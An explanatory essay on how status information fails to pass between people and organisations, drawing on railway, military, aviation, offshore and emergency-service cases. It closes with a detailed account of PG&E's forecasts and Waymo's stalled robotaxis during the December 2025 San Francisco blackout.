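The critics include Emily Patterson, who studies how people work with complex systems, and Robert Wears, an emergency physician. They hold that a form mainly helps transfer information, which is only one purpose of handover. Handover also settles who is now responsible and gives the incoming person a chance to challenge what the outgoing shift has come to take for granted. If both people concentrate on filling in boxes, they may not ask the questions that would challenge those assumptions. A completed form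 or a fluent note from an AI system can make the handover look complete even when nobody has asked them.

Doyle's *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* (2019) reports that two-thirds of the 83 papers that Clark, Stanton and Revell reviewed discussed standard protocols such as checklists. The reviewers see value in these protocols but warn that relying on them too heavily can turn a handover into one-way transmission, and that a rigid list can leave out important context. They favour fitting the method to the work. A checklist suits a power plant, which needs much the same information every day, while hospital patients vary more.

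The refinery experiment in Durban also had mixed results, since its checklist clearly improved the written notes but may not have improved what incoming operators remembered. The I-PASS programme combined a form with a spoken summary by the receiver, a two-hour workshop, role-play and feedback from senior doctors, so nobody can tell from its results which of these reduced the errors.

Control rooms with long experience seem to combine a fixed order of information with a chance for the incoming person to raise topics. Both are among the 21 strategies that Patterson and colleagues (2004) listed after observing handovers in space shuttle operations, at two nuclear plants, and in railway and ambulance dispatch. Staff also delayed the transfer of responsibility when they were worried about the state of the system. The study describes what practised teams do but doesn't show that any of it prevents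 accidents. Patterson and colleagues also acknowledge that hospitals are a very different setting.

A useful trial would give some wards a form alone and others the same form plus protected time for questions, then measure the harm to patients. Until then, a short fixed list followed by questions from the incoming person seems the safest choice. Even someone who knows nothing about the job can usefully ask, "What is not in its normal state?" On line 12, the question would probably have brought up the temporary pin. On Piper Alpha it might have failed, because the outgoing operators may not have read the permit on the desk either.

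## Who tells whom when several organisations share a system

On Piper Alpha, the maintenance supervisor and the operators at least shared a control room and a permit procedure that required them to inspect the site together. The utility and the fire service under line 12 share neither. When the controller restores the power at 14:30 without calling the fire commander, nobody breaks a rule, because no rule assigns that call to anyone.

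Inside one organisation, a manager can assign somebody to pass on a status and check later that it happened. When the status has to pass between two organisations, no manager has authority over both. The contractor's crew is on the job sheet because it has a contract with the utility, and the fire service is left off because it has none.

The same word can also mean different things to different organisations. To a utility, a line is "isolated" once staff have disconnected it from every supply. It can still pick up a dangerous voltage from a live line beside it, which is one reason technicians also earth it. A firefighter who hears "isolated" may think the line is safe to touch.

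Contracts and confidentiality can limit what people tell outsiders. A supplier may discuss a known defect only with customers who have a warranty claim, and robotaxi companies have asked regulators to keep some of their data secret. Sometimes information goes unshared only because nobody has arranged to share it, as with the pipeline flow rate at Buncefield.

Even people who are willing and able to pass on a message may assume that someone else already has. Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller who knows a call is their job fails to make it 5% of the time. Now suppose that three organisations each think another has probably called, and each calls only 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody calls is 0.7³, or about 34%, and it would take nine such organisations to do better than the one controller. If they reassure one another, the chance that nobody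 calls is higher still.

### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. Common ground lets people keep messages short. "Twelve's dead" is enough between a technician and a controller who both know which line they mean, what "dead" covers and what comes next. In 1991, Clark and Susan Brennan described how speakers keep checking that a listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The listener can show this with a nod, a sensible question or the right next action. Speakers get plenty of this evidence face to face, less on the telephone and none when they write a log entry.

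Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich and colleagues applied the idea of common ground to teamwork in 2005 and described what they called the fundamental common ground breakdown. One party wrongly believes that another knows something, and neither is aware of the mismatch. The first therefore doesn't explain, and the second doesn't ask, until something surprises them both.

Reports on three Australian wildfires suggest that such gaps are hard to notice. In *Breakdowns in coordinated decision making at and above the incident management team*, Bearman, Grunwald and colleagues (2015) classified the mismatches between teams and checked whether they had been resolved. Teams resolved 10 of 11 disagreements about how to judge the situation, but only three of 41 cases in which one team lacked information that another had. A disagreement is obvious to the people having it, and a commander can settle it. The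 three information gaps that were resolved closed only because somebody looked for the missing information.

During the Kilmore East fire of 2009, which killed 119 people, staff at one control centre drafted a public warning but did not send it, because the fire was in another centre's area and they believed that centre would send one. The other centre did not do so until much later in the day. Inquiries probably leave out many gaps that somebody closed quickly, but they should also leave out disagreements that were settled quickly, and teams still resolved nearly all the disagreements.

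### "Red flag" on the Dutch railways

ProRail, a state-owned organisation, manages the Dutch railway network. Dispatchers in its regional centres set the switches and signals and are responsible for safety on their own sections. On 19 February 2014, a track inspector and a track manager decided that four double switches and two tracks were too far below standard to stay in use. Closing them immediately would have caused chaos, so they set a deadline of 18:00. At 15:19 the track manager gave the national control room an early warning.

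Schipper and Gerrits (2017), in *Communication and Sensemaking in the Dutch Railway System*, traced much of what followed to the track manager's use of the phrase "red flags". In railway jargon, a red flag means that trains may not use a piece of track, and normally a mechanic or the fault desk tells the dispatcher immediately. The track team meant that the track would close that evening and that the national control room would organise the closure. Control room staff took this to be a routine red flag and waited for the mechanic or the fault desk to call the dispatchers.

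| Who | What they knew | Who they thought would tell the dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Track inspector | Everything, including the deadline | The national control room |
| National control room | The full details from 15:57 | The fault desk or a mechanic |
| Fault desk | The list of closures from about 16:20 | The national control room, which they thought had already done it |

The two control points discovered the mismatch at 17:08, when the national control room rang the fault desk. Both then decided they had no authority to impose the closures and asked the inspector to call.

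By then the dispatchers in area A had already been hearing rumours from train companies. One dispatcher had asked the fault desk about the rumours at 16:29 and was rebuked for acting on them. When the inspector rang at 17:27, the dispatchers refused to accept the switch closures from someone they did not regard as an expert. A mechanic called twenty minutes later with incomplete details while a train was approaching one of the switches, and a dispatcher ordered an emergency stop. At 17:54 the dispatchers decided to halt all trains around two major stations during rush hour. The inspector had given area B much the same message at 17:30, but the dispatcher there closed the switches early.

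Nobody was hurt, and it is hard to fault dispatchers for stopping trains when they could not tell which switches were safe. Any danger came in the hours before, when trains kept running over equipment that the track team had already judged too risky. An inspection that night found that three of the four switches could return to service under broader standards due to take effect two months later.

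Schipper and Gerrits had recordings of all 156 relevant telephone calls and interviewed nine of the people involved. They first mapped who told whom among 40 people for each half-hour. They measured density, the share of possible links that people used, which fell to 5% between 17:15 and 17:44. In a group of 20 people, that would be 19 of the 380 possible one-way links. They also measured betweenness, which identifies people who lie on the routes between others. An asset coordinator in the national control room ranked among the three most central people in every half-hour.

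The recordings suggest that the network did not need more calls, though the map alone could give that impression. The number of people talking jumped after 16:15, but much of what they passed on was rumour, and the dispatchers grew more suspicious with each call. The map and the recordings were both needed to show that the coordinator had the details and the connections, but did not tell the dispatchers because that seemed to be someone else's job.

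The explanation for the difference between the two regions is weaker. Schipper and Gerrits emphasise that area B's team leader was on site and calmed people down, while area A's was on call elsewhere. That may be right, but they studied only two control centres on one afternoon, and area A also had more equipment to close.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and the helicopters belonged to the same operation, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, reconstructed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), and Leveson analysed it in *Engineering a Safer World*.

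The helicopters' own unit knew where they were going, and so did part of the crew of an AWACS, an Air Force plane that carries a large radar and a team of controllers. The helicopter crews had reported to the controller who handled aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone. Another controller on the same plane handled aircraft inside the zone, including the fighters, on a different frequency. Helicopters commonly stayed on the en-route frequency after entering the zone, and nobody told these crews to change that morning, so they and the fighter pilots could not hear each other.

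The radar lost the helicopters among the mountains, and a controller removed their symbol from the screens shortly before the fighters reported a contact. The controller responsible for the zone replied that the area was clear. The fighter pilots believed they were the first friendly aircraft in the zone that day, because their orders listed the helicopters without take-off times. They queried the helicopters' transponders, but the Army crews were still using the identification code for flights outside the zone, apparently because nobody had told them that a different code applied inside it. A check of a separate, encrypted signal also failed, for reasons that investigators never fully explained. The pilots then flew past to identify the helicopters by sight and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi aircraft.

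Snook's explanation is "practical drift". Over nearly three years, each unit had adapted the written rules to its own work in ways that made sense locally. This caused problems when units that had drifted apart suddenly had to rely on each other and assumed that the others were still following the rules. Leveson puts more weight on the design of control, which divided responsibility between two controllers at a border and left unclear who was responsible for the helicopters once they had crossed it.

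The boundary between the Army and the Air Force explains the wrong code and the missing flight times well, but not why a status known to one controller did not reach another on the same plane. A single correct message from either controller would probably have prevented the attack, as would a correct identification by the pilots, who saw the helicopters.

### The collision over the Potomac

In January 2025 a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The most immediate misunderstanding between the controller and the helicopter crew was about which aircraft they were discussing. The controller told the crew about a passenger jet "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" did not reach the cockpit. Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor reported having the traffic in sight and asked to keep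 clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. "Traffic in sight" was a standard phrase and was spoken correctly, but the controller and the instructor were left with different understandings of the situation.

Some of the false assumptions were much older. The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path along the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Most of the Army pilots interviewed by investigators thought that staying at or below that altitude kept them apart from airliners. The FAA had not designed the routes for that purpose, and its chart carried no warning. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which presents the board's analysis to Congress, finds the pilots' mistake understandable. A helicopter at 200 feet over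 the eastern bank would have had about 75 feet of separation from an airliner descending normally to runway 33, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The collision happened at about 278 feet. Only one of four pilots interviewed from PSA, the company flying the airliner, knew the helicopter routes in any detail, and that pilot had flown in the area for the military.

There was plenty of evidence of the risk. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 occasions on which a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other. Each organisation could see a different part of the evidence:

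| Organisation | Data it had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Pilots' and controllers' reports, radar data, automated risk reports | Reviewers classed none of 874 automated reports from the area as a near mid-air collision |
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and some alert data | It had no access to the radar-based counts and did not identify a heightened risk |
| US Army | No routine collection from its helicopters | It did not join the shared data programme or ask the FAA for data |

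Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can order the pilots to climb or descend. If the other aircraft has no such system, its pilot may never learn that it triggered the order. Such orders occurred about 15 times a month near the airport, but helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were involved. Homendy reports that one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. This is good evidence that the missing information mattered.

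Better sharing might still not have prevented the collision. The FAA had most of the data but didn't recognise the danger. Staff in its own control tower had marked the same spot as a trouble area and proposed changes to the helicopter chart, but met resistance higher up. The NTSB names the placement of the route, the failure to review it and excessive reliance on pilots' eyesight among the probable causes, and lists the absence of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. That ordering seems right, because a warning from an Army analyst with the radar data would have helped only if the FAA had listened to an outsider after disregarding its own controllers.

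The board wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Each organisation would then at least not have to guess what the others know.

### Between companies on the Norwegian shelf

Single disasters can't show whether such problems are common. Milch and Laumann, in *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, examined 50 investigation reports on Norwegian offshore incidents from 2006 to 2016 and found that problems at the interface between companies had contributed to 22 of the incidents. Eight of those 22 could have become major accidents, such as well blowouts.

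| Problem between companies | Reports, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Nobody had ensured that staff had the right skills | 17 |
| Communication broke down | 16 |
| Roles and responsibilities were unclear | 12 |
| Quality checks were inadequate | 12 |

One gas leak shows how a contract can keep a warning from reaching the people who need it. Pipework on other facilities had vibrated, and engineers had fixed this by reversing certain control valves. The valve supplier's workshop and several units of the oil company knew this, but nobody told the contractor designing the new pipework, which later ruptured. The contractor's representatives said that once the oil company took over a facility, they heard about equipment problems only if a guarantee was involved.

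These reports can't show how common such problems are in offshore incidents generally, because Norway's regulator investigates only the more serious ones. Its usual method also has no category for relations between companies, so its investigators may well have missed some of these problems. Responsibilities were often just as unclear between departments of the same company, which counts against blaming the boundaries between organisations.

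### Liaison officers and shared displays

A liaison officer is a person from one organisation who works beside another's decision-makers. The officer knows what both sides mean by a phrase and can notice when a message has not come. In the Dutch case, a dispatcher sitting in the national control room could have asked at 15:20 who was going to tell the regions. The room had itself opened in 2010 to bring ProRail and the largest train operator together and stop regional centres from working at cross-purposes. It connected the people inside it, but they did not include the dispatchers, who had to act.

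A shared display is meant to reach everybody at once. *National Resilience Extranet Common Operating Picture*, a British government paper written before September 2013, describes the lack of a common computer system for emergency responders as a problem. Compatible computers would solve that problem, but the Dutch railway already had a log that regional controllers could read. At 16:30 the national control room had the exact switch numbers entered in it. The controllers doubted the entry, and it did not include the position in which the switches would be locked, which determined how many trains could run. A shared display works best for facts whose meaning everyone has already agreed on, while for anything else somebody still has to answer questions.

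### METHANE and the Pollock Review

Britain's police, fire and ambulance services set up a joint programme, JESIP, in 2012. Under its principles, commanders should meet in one place, communicate in plain language, coordinate, assess risk jointly and build a shared understanding of the situation. A first report from the scene follows the METHANE format: whether it is a **m**ajor incident, the **e**xact location, the **t**ype of incident, **h**azards, **a**ccess, the **n**umber of casualties, and the **e**mergency services present or needed.

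The format makes omissions visible, as the I-PASS list does in hospitals. For the grass fire, the heading "hazards" would prompt the fire commander to mention the overhead line. But the format has no heading for how long the line will stay dead, or for who will say when that changes. It standardises only the first message, and the fire service needed a message five hours later.

*The psychology of interoperability*, a review of research on the British services, reports that the Pollock Review of 2013 covered 32 major incidents from the 1980s to the 2000s and found repeated failures to work together. After the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London, for example, the public inquiry called for joint exercises and better joint planning. Later inquiries made much the same recommendations, which suggests that writing a recommendation down changes little.

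The review collects cases of failure, so it can't show how often services cooperate well. Another limitation is that JESIP commissioned it to document the problem the programme was already trying to solve.

The programme's early results were poor. An inspection that its ministerial board requested in 2015 found a "highly inconsistent national picture", according to *Review published on how the police, fire and ambulance services work together*, a press release from the police inspectorate, HMIC. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The overloaded police duty officer declared a suspected marauding attack but did not tell the fire and ambulance services, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene. The public inquiry found serious failures of joint working, and the Emergency Planning College, which had produced the Pollock Review, later devoted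 a chapter of its *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* to them. The programme's principles did not prevent these failures but may have helped at other incidents. Nobody has tested the principles against a comparison group.

### What worked at Walham

On 22 July 2007, rising floodwater threatened the Walham electricity substation in Gloucestershire, which supplied more than 500,000 homes. Fire crews, the Environment Agency and the armed forces had about 12 hours to protect it before and during high tide. They built a kilometre of flood barrier, pumped out the water and kept the substation running.

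They did so despite many of the failures that the Pollock Review later listed. McMaster and Baber (2012), in *Multi-agency operations*, found that the fire service and the Environment Agency had incompatible radios and that the military had none. The Environment Agency's staff thought the fire service had brought far too many vehicles and was in their way, but the fire commander needed many of those vehicles for pumping. Both groups were looking at the same site, so a shared display would not have settled the disagreement.

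Walham was different because people found the gaps in time and could reach someone with the power to close them. Lorries carrying parts of the barrier got stuck in a queue outside the cordon. The Environment Agency's team leader walked over to the fire commander, who had assumed the agency was managing well, and they agreed to stop all other traffic. When fuel for the pumps ran short, coordinators elsewhere told the commander that other incidents came first. A deputy chief fire officer, posted to the site as a liaison to senior command, used his authority to get the fuel delivered. The military's liaison officer had instructions to stick "like a leech" to the fire commander.

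The organisations trying to keep the building dry also had an easier task than the people at Manchester or over the Potomac. They shared a goal, the danger rose over hours, and one commander was in charge of the site. Because their radios were incompatible, the services parked an emergency vehicle on high ground and agreed that its lights and siren would mean "evacuate". This signal reached every organisation without a chain of calls, but if the siren had failed, people would have taken its silence to mean they should stay.

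McMaster and Baber interviewed only six people, starting three months after the event, and people who have succeeded may remember cooperating better than they did. A nearby substation had to shut down, cutting power to some 50,000 homes, but nobody can attribute the different outcome to teamwork without knowing how the flooding there differed. The accounts of the lorries and the fuel are still persuasive because they describe failures that the participants had no reason to invent.

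A similar arrangement would be easy to set up for Line 12. A utility employee beside the fire commander would know that a line reported "dead" might not stay dead all day, and would ask when the power was coming back. The job sheet would still need to list that employee's phone number and name the person who must call it before anyone closes the breakers.

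## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025, hour by hour

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The city had neither the roughly 12 hours' notice nor the single on-site commander that the people who protected Walham had. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped in the streets, and a few blocked firefighters and an ambulance. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the fire department, the city's Department of Emergency Management, the mayor and Waymo all needed status information from one another that day, and much of it came late.

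### The fire and the first calls

At 13:04 an electric arc inside a cubicle of switching equipment at PG&E's Mission substation started a fire. According to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering study that PG&E commissioned, automatic protection cleared the initial fault within 60 milliseconds. About 14,000 customers lost power.

Two hours later the number had risen to about 130,000, according to PG&E's running updates (2025). Much of the increase was probably deliberate. According to IBEW 1245, the union of PG&E's electricians, Dave Montoya, who took charge at the scene, found a third of the substation already out of service. Firefighters could not safely go in until the rest was dead too, so Montoya arranged the shutdown with PG&E's control centres in Concord and Vacaville. Like the firefighters under line 12, they needed to know that the equipment was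 dead, but here PG&E could make that true only by blacking out more of the city.

PG&E therefore knew before anyone else that the blackout was about to spread. The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), puts the dispatch of the first fire crew at 14:18, 74 minutes after the arc. The transport agency filed it with the state regulator on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. Barnard (2026), in *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*, reports from a city hearing on 12 February that PG&E notified the fire department at 14:30. That is 12 minutes after the first crew was dispatched, so either the time is approximate or somebody else reported the fire first.

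The emergency department waited longer. Its director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the same hearing that PG&E took two hours to notify it, Local News Matters reports. By then the outage was close to its peak. The department already knew that a substation was burning, because it runs the 911 centre that had sent the firefighters at 14:18, but PG&E had not told it how much of the city would lose power, or for how long. Carroll also said that PG&E's senior staff had not kept their own liaison to the department properly informed.

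Exponent thinks the arc most likely started on an insulating board that had been touching the metal arms of a circuit breaker, probably with help from damp and dirt. PG&E staff had photographed damage to that board in early November, seven weeks before the blackout, but they replaced the breaker and left the board in place. PG&E says it saw no sign of an imminent fire, while the city attorney says the utility knew of damaged equipment and did too little about it, according to SFist's *Report Reveals December PG&E Substation Fire, Outages Caused By Moisture Buildup* (2026). Both could be right, because staff could have photographed a burn mark without recognising it as a warning. The maintenance record that Exponent cites was titled "Water Damage", followed by the breaker's number, which would not have drawn a later reader's attention to the board. Exponent was still working on the root causes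 when it published its findings in May 2026.

### Restoration times from an algorithm

At 15:30 PG&E wrote that its online map showed power possibly returning later that day, "though we are not able to confirm that just yet". Customers who looked only at the map would have missed the warning. PG&E then gave and changed its forecasts for the last customers as follows:

| When PG&E posted it | Forecast for full restoration |
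|---|---|
| Saturday 15:30 | Possibly later that day, according to the map; not confirmed |
| Sunday 07:00 | No precise time |
| Sunday 14:00 | By 14:00 on Monday |
| Monday 17:00 | 06:00 on Tuesday |

Power was fully back at 04:31 on Tuesday, more than 63 hours after the arc. This was slightly earlier than the last forecast, and the forecast before that was wrong by over 14 hours. On Monday the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that the city could no longer have confidence in PG&E's timeline, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. The same day, PG&E's Sumeet Singh acknowledged that several alerts to customers had been inaccurate, as KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025) reports.

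A restoration time is strictly a forecast rather than a status, but people use it to make safety decisions. Someone who depends on an electric breathing machine may stay at home if the power is due back in two hours but leave if it is due back in two days. One resident told the February hearing that her husband's machine had stopped and that he fell in the dark and went to hospital, though nobody has linked his fall to a wrong forecast.

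Accounts of the software behind the forecasts differ. According to Local News Matters, Singh, by then PG&E's chief executive, testified that the company estimated restoration times with algorithms that drew on limited data. *Supervisor Alan Wong Holds Accountability Hearing on PG&E Power Outages* (2026), a press release from Wong's office, quotes Bilal Mahmood, another member of the city's legislature, calling the estimates "AI-driven" and "not functional". According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, PG&E's own executives blamed an AI tool and promised more training data and a team of people who could override it.

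This evidence establishes at most that an algorithm with too little data produced wrong times. An algorithm built on common faults, such as fallen branches, would have had few cases like a burned-out indoor substation to learn from. The mention of training data suggests machine learning, but it comes from a second-hand summary. The reported testimony also does not separate the algorithm's estimates from any that managers made, so Monday's missed deadline could have been a human judgement.

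### How the robotaxis stopped

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to remote assistance workers to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until one of them replies. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says the reply usually comes promptly.

The filing covers 12:00 to 23:00. Some traffic lights were out as early as noon, an hour before the substation fire, so those must have had another cause. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 15:00 it began calling some of them back because its own depots had lost power. At about 17:00 requests for confirmation rose well above normal and replies slowed. At about 17:55 Waymo suspended its ride service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, adds that the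 fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

During those eleven hours, 829 Waymo cars were in the area without power at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which the county transportation authority (SFCTA) puts at 63, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car by hand.

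These figures have already changed in the retelling. SFCTA's own summary says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, nearly twice as many cars as were there. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, although Waymo's figure includes cars that had parked out of the way. The 1,593 stops also don't measure how often cars failed to handle a dark signal. Waymo says some were due to congestion or other drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

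Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and says they worked well in smaller outages. In a large outage, however, all the cars send requests at once. CBS News reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars in five regions. If one in ten of the 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, there would have been 83 requests for 70 people who were also covering four other regions. As on the emergency line with four answerers, waits grow steeply once there is no spare capacity. A waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it, possibly including other robotaxis.

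The cars correctly detected that each traffic light was dark, but they had no information showing that the whole district had lost power. Waymo's staff could have worked that out by 15:00, because their own depots had lost power too. They had no way to mark an area as blacked out for the fleet, so they answered much the same question junction by junction.

Waymo has not explained why the surge came two hours after the outage peaked. Sunset was just before 17:00, and darkness may have lowered the confidence of the cars' software, or the streets may have been filling up for the evening, but both explanations are guesses.

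### Overloaded staff or lost mobile coverage?

Other accounts blame the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), published two days after the fire, says the blackout knocked out cellular networks and presents the incident as a case of robotaxis losing contact with the people who help them. CBS News says outright that the cars lost communication with their base when 5G failed. In the same CBS report, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, says the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blames regulators for requiring one.

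Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better. Waymo says the queue of requests grew sharply, which cars with no connection couldn't have caused. Most of the stopped cars later drove off without anyone coming to fetch them, as would be expected if they had been waiting for an answer. The CBS report itself includes Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed that night.

The timing does not rule out a loss of mobile coverage. Cars that lost their connection at once would have stopped soon after 13:04, not at 17:00, but mobile masts often have batteries that last a few hours, so coverage could have failed later. Waymo is the only source for the number of requests, and it has a reason to prefer an explanation that it can fix with a software update. Poor coverage may well have delayed some of the replies. A log of when each car sent its request, when the request reached a person and when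 the answer arrived would settle the question, but Waymo has not published one.

People draw opposite lessons from Waymo's account, even if it is right. Riggs thinks the cars should have been free to cross without confirmation from remote staff, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026, reprinted from the *San Francisco Chronicle*). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that federal rules should ensure backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo has mostly chosen to let the cars cross without confirmation. Fewer confirmation requests would certainly have shortened the queue on 20 December. But in an earthquake, a dark signal may be near a cracked road or a gas leak, and the cars would have good reason to request confirmation.

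### Thirty-one calls to the hotline

Emergency workers who want a Waymo car moved can call a hotline. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls. The city says dispatchers spent most of that time waiting, though it can't document this in detail. One call lasted 53 minutes, and if the total includes it, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The calls would have occupied one dispatcher for just over half of the five hours, on a day when 911 calls were about 40% above average.

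San Francisco lists three incidents in which Waymo cars impeded the fire department. The first came at 14:20, when the crew arriving at the burning substation found a robotaxi blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units. This was long before the surge in requests, so a queue at remote assistance does not readily explain it. The other two overlapped in the early evening:

| Time | The city | Waymo |
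|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | | Requests from cars climb above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th streets; a stopped robotaxi blocks its way | |
| 17:28 | Staff ring the hotline about the ambulance | |
| 17:32 | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and send robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area | |
| 17:37 | Dispatchers send a second message | |
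| 17:43 | A dispatcher rings the hotline because a robotaxi is blocking Grant Avenue and a fire unit can't get through | |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a fire truck blocked on Grant Avenue | |
| 17:53 | The dispatcher is still on hold | |
| 17:55 | Staff ring again about the ambulance to ask when help will come | Waymo suspends its ride service |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not describe the patient's condition or explain why the crew could not find another route. The first fire unit reached the Grant Avenue fire within four minutes, so the robotaxi delayed only the reinforcements.

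At a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer said the company knew of a small number of stops in front of emergency vehicles, "of short duration". Waymo was still reviewing its logs, but the city had called Waymo twice about the ambulance on the night of the blackout. Three weeks later, Waymo said in a filing that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

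At a second city hearing, on 2 March, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from cars, according to SFCTA. This suggests that the hotline shared staff with remote assistance, or that hotline staff needed the busy remote assistants to get a car moved. Either way, the hotline that emergency services used to report a stuck car was likely to fail when many cars were stuck.

But the hotline had also failed without a citywide blackout. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. San Francisco therefore had six months' notice that its official channel was unreliable.

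### What the mayor knew

Lurie was at the Department of Emergency Management on 20 December when he sent the text at 17:46. It was the first of five messages over three hours, which the *Chronicle* later obtained. He asked the co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, for the fleet's status and passed on the locations of stuck cars. Her first replies were a thumbs-up symbol, which shows that a message has arrived but, unlike a read-back, doesn't show what the receiver understood or intends to do.

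At 20:24, after the two had also spoken by phone, Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear. She added that her teams had cleared them before 19:00 and had said they would tell the mayor, and she apologised for "that disconnect." Lurie asked, "So your cars are off the roads completely?" Mawakana confirmed that rides had stopped and said every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

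Waymo had suspended the service two and a half hours earlier, and Lurie's question suggests that he had not heard this promptly. The texts don't prove it, because no record of the phone call is public and he may have been checking something Mawakana had already told him. There is stronger evidence that Waymo failed to report the cleared locations, because Mawakana apologised for it. Her teams had apparently promised to inform the mayor, and nobody had made sure they did.

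The mayor's question also shows that "suspended" was ambiguous, because the cars were still on the streets after Waymo ended the rides. Waymo told them to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves, and each returning car might have had to cross more dark junctions. A widely shared video showed a jam outside one depot. The city received the most reports about robotaxis between 18:00 and 20:00, after the suspension, but some may have concerned cars that had stopped earlier, because people often wait before they complain.

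### The failures by type

| Status | From and to | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The substation is on fire | PG&E to the fire department | No crew on its way for 74 minutes | Sent late |
| Much of the city is losing power | PG&E to the emergency department | First notice after about two hours | Sent late |
| Power will be back at a given time | PG&E to customers and the mayor | Several alerts were inaccurate | Wrong at the source |
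| Power will be back by 14:00 on Monday | PG&E to the public | Its posted updates kept this time until 17:00 on Monday | Not withdrawn |
| The whole district is dark | Waymo's staff to its cars | Staff had no means of telling the fleet | Not sent |
| You can cross this junction | Remote assistance to a car | Some cars waited for minutes | Sent late |
| A car is blocking this street | Dispatchers to Waymo | Dispatchers waited on hold | Sent late |
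| The reported locations are clear | Waymo to the mayor | He heard more than an hour later | Sent late |
| Service is suspended | Waymo to the mayor | He had to ask whether the cars had left the roads | Possibly misunderstood |

Some of these labels are debatable. An analyst could label the missing status of the district "never produced", since Waymo had no way of recording it. PG&E might object to the Monday row, because Singh warned of a delay at a news conference that afternoon. No message in the table clearly went to the wrong party.

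The five messages were late for different reasons. Two waited in queues for Waymo's staff, and more staff or fewer questions would have shortened both queues. PG&E's notices to the city and Waymo's news for the mayor could have been delivered by phone, but nobody called in time.

PG&E had the firefighters' plans of the substation only on paper, which made them difficult to share and to read in the rain, according to KTVU's *PG&E CEO promises change at SF hearing on December mass power outage*. This problem doesn't fit any of the seven types. The information reached the right people, but they could hardly use it, much as in the cases that Turner collected.

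### A trade secret on a public road

The January conference was part of a review of robotaxi rules by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service. CPUC's transcript, *Prehearing Conference* (2026), records the judge, Robert Mason, asking Waymo's lawyer whether the number of stopped vehicles was confidential. The lawyer said yes. When Mason asked how, the lawyer said a competitor could combine the number with a map of the dark signals and learn how intensively Waymo used its fleet. Mason asked whether even the raw number by itself was confidential, if it were, say, 75, and the lawyer said it was.

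On 30 January Waymo released the number anyway, along with the figures of 829 cars and 96%. It called this a voluntary disclosure that did not affect its confidentiality claim over other stop data. The city still has no access to the length and location of each stop, although Waymo sends the regulator detailed reports. At the March hearing the company also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

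Waymo's argument for secrecy is weak for a single total, because a competitor can learn very little from one number covering eleven hours and a third of a city, and publishing it has done no obvious damage. The argument is stronger for a list of every stop by time and place, from which a rival could learn where the cars wait and which districts are busy. But the city needs this list to find out whether cars tend to stall near fire stations or on ambulance routes. Waymo could give it to the emergency services under an agreement not to publish it, and release totals by district and hour to everyone else. San Francisco wants more disclosure than that, and has asked the CPUC to reject secrecy altogether for stops on public roads. It has also asked the CPUC to avoid a repeat of the disputes over ride-hailing companies' data, which the city says have lasted more than a decade.

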